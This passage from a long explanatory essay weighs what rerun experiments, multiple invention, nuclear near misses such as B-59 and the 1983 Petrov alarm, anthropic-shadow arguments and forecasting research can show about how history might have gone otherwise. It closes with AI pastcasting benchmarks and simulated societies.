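When people could see the download counts, those in the same world agreed more about the best songs, but the favourites differed more from one world to another. Someone who saw only one world might easily have concluded that its clear favourite was bound to win. Historians are in the same position, since they see only one world, in which some party, company or machine came out well ahead. If success attracts more success, a large lead is weak evidence that the same winner would emerge again.

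Salganik and colleagues suspect that real markets are even less predictable, because advertising and reviews add to the copying. But the experiment can't show how much the outcome of a war or a revolution would vary, and nobody can restart those. Researchers can rerun simulated societies, however, and have used them to score people's judgement.

### Going back to the freezer

Bacteria allow a more informative kind of rerun, from chosen moments in a long history. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. They live in flasks of liquid on a small daily ration of glucose. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample. The bacteria survive freezing, so the laboratory can thaw them years later and start again from that point.

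After about 15 years and 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that it was still the only one to do so after 30 years.

There were two plausible explanations for the new ability. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or a fairly ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier changes in that particular population. If the first explanation is right, frozen samples from every period should have the same tiny chance of evolving the ability. If the second is right, later samples should have a better chance.

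In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) thawed samples from many points in the population's past and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from 60 strains taken from the first 15,000 generations. Later strains produced citrate users significantly more often. Blount and colleagues concluded that some change had made the ability easier to evolve by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before it appeared, though someone watching the flask at that point would have seen nothing related to citrate.

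*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* separates two easily confused meanings of "contingency". The first is that the same starting point can lead to different results, as it did for the songs and for the twelve identical populations, only one of which succeeded. The second is that a result depends on an earlier state, as the thawed samples demonstrate. A result can depend heavily on an earlier event and still be close to certain once that event has happened.

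Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the usual reading of the citrate story as one of rare luck. When their group grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured citrate users, the ability to use citrate evolved in as few as 12 to 100 generations. This doesn't contradict the replays, because Lenski's flasks supplied fresh glucose every day and the bacteria had easier ways to improve. But the same innovation was rare in one environment and evolved quickly in another, so calling it contingent means little without saying what was held fixed.

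### Would somebody else have invented it?

People argue in much the same way about technology. If an inventor had died young, would someone else have made the invention?

People who think technology is convergent cite simultaneous invention as evidence. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives the example of the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that people had repeatedly rediscovered the phenomenon itself since at least the early nineteenth century. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of the light bulb that names 23 inventors before Edison. In a later book, Kelly (2010) compares this pattern with biological evolution, where separate lineages often arrive at the same form.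 He suggests that a rerun of history might produce much the same inventions in much the same order, but admits that only an actual rerun could prove it.

Lists of this kind count the inventions that several people made but leave out those that only one person made, so they can't show how common independent invention is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy reviews attempts to estimate the rate. He tentatively puts it at 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries, and puts the chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8%. Rates are higher for ideas that people already know will be important, because more people are working on them. The famous examples are therefore real but unrepresentative, although people usually want to know about the important inventions.

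Lenski's frozen bacteria suggest another weakness in the argument. Von Ohain and Whittle knew the same physics and had the same piston engines to improve on. They resemble two samples thawed from a late generation, when most of what the innovation needed was already in place. The fact that both men invented the jet engine is good evidence that it was close by the 1930s, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a world that had diverged from ours in 1700 would have had one.

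Civilisations that developed apart come nearer to a replay from an early generation. People in the Americas and in Eurasia separately invented farming, writing and cities, which supports Kelly. One objection, in an American Scientist review of Kelly's book, is that the Maya, Aztecs and Incas never developed the wheel. But archaeologists have found small wheeled figures from ancient Mexico, so somebody there had the idea. Nobody is known to have built a cart, perhaps because there were no horses or oxen to pull one.

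The argument for contingency starts from the number of possible technologies. If inventions are combinations of existing parts, 100 parts can make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three, and about 10<sup>30</sup> sets of any size. Inventors can try only a tiny fraction of these, and which ones they try depends on who happens to be working on what.

Early leads can reinforce themselves. In a simple model, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the balls represent sales of two equally good machines, each new buyer is more likely to choose the one that has sold more. The red share fluctuates at first and then settles. It may settle near 90% in one run and near 20% in another, and every long-run share is equally likely. In each run the market becomes stable, and the leading machine looks as though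 it deserves its position even though the two are equally good.

Real technologies are seldom exactly equal, and a much better one can overcome a late start. But technologies that sell more also get improved more, so one that was only slightly ahead may become better because engineers spent decades working on it and ignored its rival. Anyone who compares the two today will find advantages that explain the winner's success but did not exist when it first took the lead.

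In *Are technologies inevitable?*, Clancy draws on many separate bodies of research and concludes that path dependence (his term for the lasting influence of early events) is probably quite strong but limited. There may be an enormous number of possible technologies but only a small number of useful ones. Inventors can also look ahead, which evolution can't, and they can discover the same laws of nature by many routes. He expects that a rerun of history would produce most of the major kinds of technology sooner or later, but with large differences in timing, order and details. This seems a reasonable reading of patchy evidence, although no experiment has rerun anything larger than a website or a laboratory flask.

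### When, and in what form

"Someone else would have done it" usually means only that the invention would still have happened. People then treat it as though it meant nothing would have changed, which is a much stronger claim.

The effect of being first to invent something can depend mostly on how soon someone else would have invented it. Suppose a vaccine saves 100,000 lives a year, and a second team would have produced it three years after the first. The first team's work saved 300,000 people, far fewer than the vaccine will save in total. Similarly, delaying a dangerous invention by three years prevents the harm it would have done in that time, and the delay helps more if people use it to prepare. For an ordinary invention, the wait for someone else to invent it could be very long. If Clancy's 8% chance per decade stayed constant, the chance of reinvention within fifty years would be only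 about one in three.

We can sometimes measure the delay directly, when people ignore or lose a discovery and others have to make it again. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 several botanists arrived at them independently. Biologists would evidently have found these laws even if Mendel had not, but it took them another 34 years.

The form of an invention can differ as well. According to INSEAD Knowledge, scholars have argued for decades over what counts as two people having the same idea. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both filed patents on the integrated circuit in 1959, and both appear on lists of simultaneous inventors. But Kilby's first circuits had fine gold wires attached by hand, while Noyce's design printed the connections onto the silicon, which made mass production practical. Without Noyce, there would still have been an integrated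 circuit that year, but it might have remained an expensive component for missiles until someone else thought of printing the connections.

The runner-up's distance behind the leader is some guide to how long a technology would have been delayed without the leader, but it can understate the delay. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the patent office on the same day, so the telephone probably wouldn't have been delayed long without Bell. But a runner-up may be close behind only because there is a leader. Rivals copy each other, poach each other's staff and raise money by pointing to each other's progress, so the runner-up might have been years slower if the leader had never started. The same problem applies to the claim that AI would have arrived anyway.

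## What can near misses teach a world that survived them?

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. At several moments, the Cold War might have become a nuclear war. Nobody can restart it from an earlier point, as Lenski's laboratory does with frozen samples of bacteria, so people study these near misses for clues about the histories that did not happen.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) asks how organisations can learn from rare events. An organisation can study the few events it has more closely, or it can simulate experience it has never had. It can simulate experience by treating near misses as if they were small accidents, or by changing a detail of a real event and working out what would have followed.

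Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents, and a safety officer can learn more from them than from an accident count of zero. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a month of surveillance at four American airports in which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. But at John F. Kennedy airport, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 encounters.

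Imagining how a near miss could have gone worse can help too. After New York's subway narrowly escaped serious flooding, planners imagined the tunnels full of water. They realised that the water would ruin signal equipment that was hard to replace, and the transit authority decided to remove this equipment whenever a flood looked likely. This helped trains start running again quickly after a later flood.

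Near misses can mislead because the learner supplies the data. Anyone can inspect the wreckage of a collision, but whether a near collision occurred is partly a matter of opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety*, American regulators counted a near miss whenever a pilot believed one had occurred, however far apart the aircraft were. With an imagined variant, the learner invents both the event and the outcome. That did little harm in the subway case, because engineers know how water affects signals. But a strategist who already thinks that nuclear wars start easily will imagine variants that escalate, and may then count them as evidence for that belief.

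### On board B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships tracked a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The ships' logs confirm that they tracked and signalled the submarine and that it surfaced that evening. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, has published the logs alongside Soviet accounts of what happened on board, which are much harder to reconcile.

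One account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. In the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, raging that they would sink the American ships even if they died doing it. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two officers, including brigade chief of staff Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

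Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, American planes were flying low over it with searchlights and firing their guns nearby. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Ketov said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

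Ketov was not on board, and Orlov was not on the conning tower. Arkhipov was on the conning tower, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. He did offer a counterfactual, in which the captain might have dived by instinct, and once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the plane was firing at the submarine or around it. "That is war," he said. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident.

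There is good evidence that a frightened captain with a nuclear torpedo thought he was under attack, but the popular story that Arkhipov vetoed a launch is much less certain. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) notes that in other accounts the submarine was never close to firing.

Even a launch might not have led to nuclear war, since Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. Suppose that Savitsky's order had a 50% chance of reaching the torpedo officer, that the crew then had a 50% chance of firing, and that the explosion had a 40% chance of starting a nuclear war. The incident would then have had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. If the three figures were instead 20%, 25% and 20%, the chance would have been 1%. The surviving testimony is consistent with both sets of figures.

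### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that tensions were high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

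Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, accepts Petrov's account but disputes the popular claim that he saved the world, in a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). That claim depends on the Soviet Union having been ready to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. Podvig says it had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In his view, a warning could at most have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles before nuclear weapons exploded on its soil.

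Petrov was also not the last safeguard. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, and at least three command centres above him would have assessed it. Podvig is certain one of them would have recognised the mistake. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, thought Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if told an attack was under way.

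Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. But his argument about launch policy is stronger than a guess about how frightened men would have behaved, because it rests on evidence of how the Soviet Union had built and organised its forces. If he is right, the 1983 alarm was much less likely to cause a war than the confusion on B-59, where a few exhausted men had a nuclear torpedo on board.

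### Surviving twenty near misses

Experts also disagree about the record as a whole. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Tertrais's *"On the brink"—really?* (2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". None of them led to nuclear war, but does that help to decide between these views?

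Suppose there have been 20 near misses, and each had the same chance, p, of escalating to nuclear war. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p)<sup>20</sup>.

The chance of survival is 12% if p is 10% and 82% if p is 1%, so survival was almost seven times as likely at the lower value of p. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should now be about 87% confident in the lower one. Someone who was 90% confident in the higher value should still favour it, but with only about 57% confidence.

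Survival is much weaker evidence that the risk is even lower than 1%. If each near miss had a 0.1% chance of escalating, the chance of surviving 20 would be 98%, not much higher than the 82% for a 1% risk.

The result also depends on how many near misses are counted. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), the journalist says the Pentagon's list of 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents contains errors and omits important events. Bennett warns that secrecy makes any public list of close calls biased and incomplete, much as technologies abandoned early tend to leave few traces. Other lists may be too long, because incidents that had no real chance of escalating can be included for making good stories.

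| Number of near misses | Chance of surviving all at 10% each | Chance of surviving all at 1% each | How strongly survival favours 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 55% | About 300 to 1 |

Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the Second World War, which did end in nuclear attacks. Adding dozens of harmless incidents to such a list lowers the average danger without changing how dangerous the B-59 incident was, so the list's length is not overwhelming evidence that near misses are fairly safe.

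We also learn surprisingly little about the yearly risk of nuclear war from a longer list of near misses. Twenty near misses in eighty years, each with a 1% chance of escalating, give an 82% chance of surviving them all and a yearly risk of about 0.25%. If there were 60 and the chance of surviving them all was the same, each had only about a 0.33% chance of escalating, and the yearly risk is again about 0.25%. We cannot tell from survival alone whether there were a few dangerous incidents or many milder ones. To learn more from near misses than from eighty years without a nuclear war, we need separate evidence of how close each one came, such as Podvig's evidence about Soviet launch policy. Baum and colleagues decline to estimate the probabilities because experts disagree about how close the incidents came and the estimates would involve too much guesswork.

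The formula also assumes that the near misses were independent. Suppose there was a 50% chance that leaders on both sides were so afraid of nuclear war that no incident could have started one, and that otherwise each incident had a 20% chance of escalating. Before anyone knows which is true, each incident still has a 10% chance of escalating, but the chance of surviving all 20 is about 51% instead of 12%. Survival would then be good evidence that those leaders were cautious, but their successors might not be.

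One near miss can also change how dangerous the next one is. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, which may have made later misunderstandings less dangerous. Chatham House doubts that the hotline made communication in a crisis as reliable as people imagine.

### The histories with nobody left to study them

Some philosophers think the calculation is flawed from the start, because nobody could look back and find that humanity had died out. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from their observed frequency will systematically underestimate it. They focus mainly on asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that left no observers.

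In their best-known example, applied here to 100 planets, each planet has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. On average, 50 planets have no eruption, 5 have one that life survives, and 45 lose all life. Only 5 of the 55 planets that still have life, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, 5.5 times as high.

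If a nuclear war would certainly kill everyone, the argument appears to make the calculation useless. Every observer who looks back on 20 near misses will find that humanity survived them all, whether each had a 1% or a 10% chance of escalating. Among such observers, the 82% and 12% chances of survival both become 100%, so survival is not evidence for one escalation risk over the other. Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had argued similarly in 2005 that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out frequent sterilising catastrophes.

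Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. In his example, someone seeks out ten living centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is hardly evidence for the diet, because living people can't have had a fatal heart attack, however unhealthy their diet. But if the same person had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence. Defenders of the anthropic shadow treat humanity like the centenarians, whereas Thomas argues that our survival is informative.

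To test this, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would have existed even if life here had died out. Because she could have discovered that humanity was extinct, nobody would object if she took its survival as evidence of low risk. He argues that humans who know the same facts about the Earth should reach the same conclusion. A human knows only one additional fact, "I am the human and not the Martian", which is not evidence about how often volcanoes erupt.

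He also explains why using the 5.5 figure as a correction is wrong. The example starts with a known 50% risk and works out what survivors will see, but real survivors have seen a 9% frequency and want to know the risk. On a planet with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, life has about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting 20 periods. If the chance of an eruption is 9%, life has about an 18% chance of lasting that long. People with a long history and few eruptions therefore probably live on a planet where eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this effect cancels out survivors' tendency to see fewer eruptions than the true risk implies, so with enough data the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

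In Thomas's main model, people know how deadly eruptions are and want to know how often they happen. We know roughly how often near misses happen and want to know how likely they are to escalate. But Thomas also considers a case in which every eruption is fatal. This case has the same structure as the nuclear calculation, because each period in which the volcano might have erupted is like a near miss that might have escalated. If he is right, the 12% and 82% figures still hold.

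Toby Crisford had argued against the shadow on the EA Forum in 2022. The dispute isn't entirely settled, because Thomas's argument depends on a contested view about how people should reason from being one particular observer rather than another. Thomas acknowledges this, but his view has the advantage that ordinary reasoning about coins and volcanoes doesn't depend on how many observers there might have been.

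For nuclear war, the disagreement makes only a modest difference, because a war would probably leave some survivors. Suppose that a war would have had a 50% chance of leaving no observers. Even if we accept the shadow argument and consider only histories with observers, 22% of those histories have had no war if each near miss had a 10% chance of escalating, and 90% if each had a 1% chance. Someone who initially thought the two chances equally likely should then be 81% confident in the 1% chance, compared with 87% on Thomas's view. Disagreement about how many real near misses there were could change the answer much more.

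### Warning or reassurance

Surviving 20 near misses is evidence that they are less dangerous, but a manager who has survived one should feel only very slightly safer. An incident with a 10% chance of disaster ends safely 90% of the time, and one with a 1% chance ends safely 99% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should be about 52% confident in the 1% figure after a single escape.

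The same escape can be strong evidence that such incidents are common. Suppose the manager thought it equally likely that they happen about once every four years or about once a century. If one happens this year, she should be about 96% confident in the higher rate. Overall, she should usually be more worried than before.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when chance prevented the disaster. They distinguish how risky a situation feels from its statistical risk, which may not have changed.

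How people describe the escape also matters. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, summarises later research on this by Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague. People took substantially fewer precautions after a near miss when information about it emphasised how well the safeguards had worked, but not when it emphasised that luck had prevented an accident. Someone could describe B-59 either way, as proof that Soviet officers were level-headed or as a case in which a blocked stairway helped to prevent a nuclear attack.

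The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes a table of near collisions between aircraft that is meant to separate luck from skill. A near collision is "critical" if the aircraft missed each other by chance, usually by less than 100 feet. A different category covers encounters that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted. This classification still relies on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, but it prevents an airline from counting a lucky escape as good flying.

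Leaders can also help an organisation recognise its near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that NASA was better at recognising near misses, rather than treating them as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. The evidence comes from a real organisation, but other things at NASA may have changed along with what its leaders emphasised.

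Nuclear forces have made some changes after incidents. After mishandling six nuclear warheads in 2007, the US Air Force changed its procedures and began labelling nuclear weapons in storage hangars with placards. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 led to what Podvig calls a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the warning system's chief designer. But Chatham House argues that secrecy prevents nuclear-armed states from learning as much as they could. The story of B-59 became public only in 1995, so for more than thirty years the US Navy had little chance to learn that a Soviet captain might have mistaken its signals for the start of a war.

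## How well do people and AI models judge what would have happened?

Podvig and Blair, both experts on nuclear forces, disagreed about what Moscow would have done if Petrov had confirmed the false alarm of 1983. Nobody can check who was right, so psychologists have looked for indirect ways to measure how well people judge what would have happened. Some researchers now ask AI models related questions.

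### Ronald Reagan and the Soviet Union

In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived without Reagan. Conservatives tended to think it probably would have, while liberals tended to think it would have collapsed anyway and that Reagan had, if anything, slowed the collapse. Tetlock found that the answers tracked political ideology so closely that he could have used the question to measure it.

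One side may still have been right. But if the experts had relied mainly on what they knew about the Soviet economy or Gorbachev's motives, we would expect more conservatives to have given the liberal answer, and more liberals the conservative one. An expert's answer would therefore have given a minister better evidence about the expert's politics than about the Soviet Union.

In the interview *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in 1984 liberals feared Reagan was driving the Soviet leaders towards a harsher regime, while conservatives thought the system could not change. Neither side predicted Gorbachev's reforms, but both explained them easily afterwards. Tetlock also found that when experts were 85% confident in a forecast, they were right only about 65% to 70% of the time. There is no comparable figure for historical counterfactuals, because nobody can count how many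 were right.

The experts seldom disagreed about whether an event could have turned out differently. Liberals and conservatives both accept that Reagan nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981, and that Hitler could easily have died in the trenches of the First World War, but they disagree about what would have followed. Tetlock compares judging those consequences to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

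Some of the disagreement about Reagan may still come from a vague antecedent, as it can with Munich. If the gunman had killed Reagan, Vice President George H. W. Bush would have taken over, but if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, Jimmy Carter would have stayed in office.

People also differ in how far their imagined histories depart from the real one. One person concludes that if the archduke had survived at Sarajevo, there would have been no world war, no Bolshevik regime and no Nazis. Another thinks history would soon have returned to its course, because the European powers were bound to fight sooner or later. These are the contingent and convergent views of history, and Tetlock thinks people's preference between them reveals a lot about their theories of how the world works. An adviser who wants to know why two experts disagree should therefore ask each of them what would have returned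 history to its course, or what would have prevented that.

It isn't clear whether people's counterfactuals shape their politics or the other way round. If someone supports high military spending because they think it brought down the Soviet Union, evidence from Soviet archives might change their mind. But if they already supported the spending and invented the counterfactual to defend it, they will probably find another counterfactual.

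### Imagining other endings to the Cuban missile crisis

Someone who never considers how things might have gone differently may come to believe that whatever happened had to happen. That is a risk of avoiding counterfactuals altogether, as historians who dislike them might recommend. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied the opposite risk, that imagining alternatives makes them seem too likely.

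Researchers asked experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. They used the answers to plot how likely each kind of ending seemed as the crisis went on. The two curves should be mirror images. If the chance of a peaceful ending was 70% on a given day, the chance of a violent one must have been 30%.

When experts simply estimated how likely the Cuban missile crisis was to end peacefully and how likely it was to turn violent, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Other experts first considered detailed ways in which the crisis could have turned violent, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer. Their probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

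An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert gives a peaceful ending a 70% chance and a violent one 30%. The expert then considers four ways the fighting could have started, and gives a clash at sea 15%, an American air strike 20%, an invasion of Cuba 15% and a Soviet move against Berlin 10%. Only one of these could have come first, so their probabilities add up to a 60% chance of violence, twice the original figure. With the 70% for peace, the total is 130%. The expert has learned nothing new about 1962, but a specific story seems more likely because it is easier to picture than "some kind of violence".

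People who read about near misses run the same risk. After reading detailed accounts of B-59, the 1983 alarm and a dozen other incidents, they may give each one a plausible chance of having led to nuclear war without noticing the combined probability those chances imply.

Yet imagining alternatives has also improved people's judgement by reducing hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember one's earlier predictions after learning what happened, usually by thinking that one saw it coming. In a study that Tetlock dates to 2005, forecasters tried to recall the predictions they had made before the outcome was known. Those who first thought about other ways events could have turned out remembered their predictions more accurately than those who did not.

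The two findings are compatible. Knowing the outcome makes the alternatives seem less likely than they did beforehand, while picturing them in detail makes them seem more likely. Picturing them could therefore help a historian with strong hindsight bias, but it could lead one who already takes the alternatives seriously to overestimate their likelihood.

The evidence for the benefit is also stronger than it might look, because the researchers knew the correct answer, which was each forecaster's original prediction. In the missile crisis study they could show that the probabilities were inconsistent, but not which ones were wrong. If the expert in the example shrinks all the figures in proportion until they total 100%, peace falls from 70% to 54%. The figures are then consistent, but there is no particular reason to think that 54% is more accurate than 70%.

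A persuasive explanation is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In a large forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, Tetlock's team told some forecasters that it would judge their accuracy and others that it would judge their reasoning. The second group wrote explanations that helped other people forecast better, but their own forecasts were less accurate. This is worrying for historical counterfactuals, because readers have little except the explanation to judge them by.

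### Forecasting both branches before a decision

One way to avoid hindsight bias is to ask for judgements before anyone knows the outcome. Tetlock imagines that, just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, forecasters had predicted what would happen if the United States invaded and if it didn't. After the invasion, researchers could have identified the forecasters who foresaw the conflict between Sunni and Shia Muslims. Tetlock suggests it would be reasonable to give more weight to those forecasters' predictions for an Iraq without an invasion.

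The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave the conflict an 80% chance would have scored (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters both gave the conflict an 80% chance if the United States invaded, but one put the chance without an invasion at 10% and the other at 60%. They get the same score of 0.04, but the first thinks invading would raise the risk by 70 percentage points and the second by only 20. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to invade another country, and nothing that happened in Iraq could show which forecaster was right.

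A forecaster's accuracy about what happened is evidence of their accuracy about what would have happened otherwise only if the two questions require similar knowledge. Axelrod pointed out that forecasters who correctly predict whether Washington will invade Iraq may know a lot about Washington but little about Iraq. Success on one question about Iraqi politics is better evidence of success on another. But even then, forecasters who correctly predicted conflict might have been pessimists who would have predicted it in any circumstances.

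The wording of the questions can also mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks and how many if it doesn't. Governments are more likely to require masks when the pandemic is bad, so the difference between the answers doesn't reflect the effect of masks alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mild wave would kill 100,000 people without masks and a severe one 400,000, that the two are equally likely, and that requiring masks cuts deaths by 10%. The government has a 20% chance of requiring masks in a mild wave and an 80% chance in a severe one. A forecaster who knows all this should predict 306,000 deaths if the government requires masks and 160,000 if it doesn't. The first prediction is nearly double the second because the government is more likely to require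 masks in a severe wave, even though the forecaster is certain that masks save lives.

This is again Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. Karger and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same in the short run. The forecasters then don't have to think about what would lead a government to adopt it.

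Forecasts about the branch that nobody will observe still can't be checked against an outcome, so Karger and colleagues propose scoring forecasters against each other. They would divide people with strong forecasting records into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same.

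The method could fail if no forecaster makes an effort. Three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century could all answer zero, agree perfectly and collect the prize. Karger and colleagues show that skipping the research stops being the best strategy if at least one forecaster always works hard, the others know it, and they also expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

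Karger and colleagues first tested their method, in which forecasters predict each other's forecasts, on questions that had answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to this method did as well as forecasters scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a group with no incentive to be accurate. The researchers then asked highly accurate forecasters to estimate how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The forecasters' answers converged, and the researchers argue that the resulting recommendations stand up well in hindsight.

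The first experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try, but it can't rule out two groups making the same mistake about a history that never happened. Two panels of conservative experts would have predicted each other's answers about Reagan very well, and so would two panels of liberals. Choosing forecasters with strong records reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because those records cover only events that someone could observe.

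### Predicting what the archives will show

Historians can also make predictions that can be checked later. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a practice they call retrodiction, in which historians say what they expect to find in documents nobody has opened yet. For example, the British National Archives hold back many government files for twenty years, and historians often know that a file exists without knowing what it contains.

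Historians already make such predictions without stating them. At least one concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. He had no direct evidence for this, and later archival work found that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades. If he had written down what he expected the files to contain and how confident he was, other historians could have learned about his judgement as well as the debts.

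Gill and colleagues suggest that historians could add a paragraph of predictions to an article, or publish a report before they visit an archive. They could also look for predictions in older books and check them against evidence that has since come out. The most ambitious proposal is a tournament in which the organisers collect newly released documents and ask historians who haven't seen them to predict what they show. With enough questions, a tournament could show which kinds of historian predict best.

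In Tetlock's earlier forecasting tournaments, experts who explained the world with one big idea ("hedgehogs") did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas ("foxes") did somewhat better. Nobody yet knows whether the same is true of predictions about the past, because Gill and colleagues describe how to run such a tournament but do not report results.

Gill and colleagues distinguish retrodictions from counterfactuals, because a retrodiction is about what really happened. But it can test the causal claim behind a counterfactual. If Reagan's military spending drove Soviet reform, the records of Soviet leaders' meetings should show them worrying about that spending when they chose to reform. If they hardly mentioned it and talked mostly about shortages and falling oil revenue, the conservative account looks weaker. The political scientists Randall Schweller and William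 Wohlforth published predictions of this sort in 2000 so that others could test their explanation of the Soviet retreat from the Cold War.

Even a successful prediction would not settle the counterfactual. Soviet leaders might have cited American spending in every meeting, yet the economy might have forced them to reform even without it. Documents that record what people worried about can't show what they would have done without one of those worries. The available documents are also not a random sample, since wars destroy some records and governments withhold the most sensitive ones longest.

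AI models can take a version of this test that people can't. A historian can't forget how the Cold War ended, but a model could be trained only on texts written before then. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, calls the method pastcasting. The third edition of its benchmark contains 1,907 questions about events that have already happened. For each question, the model has to make a forecast as of an earlier date, and it can search tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the answer was known.

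It is hard to make sure that the model has no access to the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into these tests in several ways, so that a model appears to predict what it has in effect looked up. It is safer to ask about events that haven't happened yet and then wait. Either way, researchers can score forecasts only against what happened, so a model could do very well on all 1,907 questions and still be poor at judging what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

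### Artificial societies with known causes

A simulated world removes this limit because its designers can change one thing and run it again. They also know what causes what, since they wrote the rules. For example, the residents of an artificial city might belong to two groups and move whenever too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. A researcher who sees only the resulting map might think the residents insist on living apart, although a fairly mild preference is enough to produce heavy segregation. The designers can check that explanation against the actual rule.

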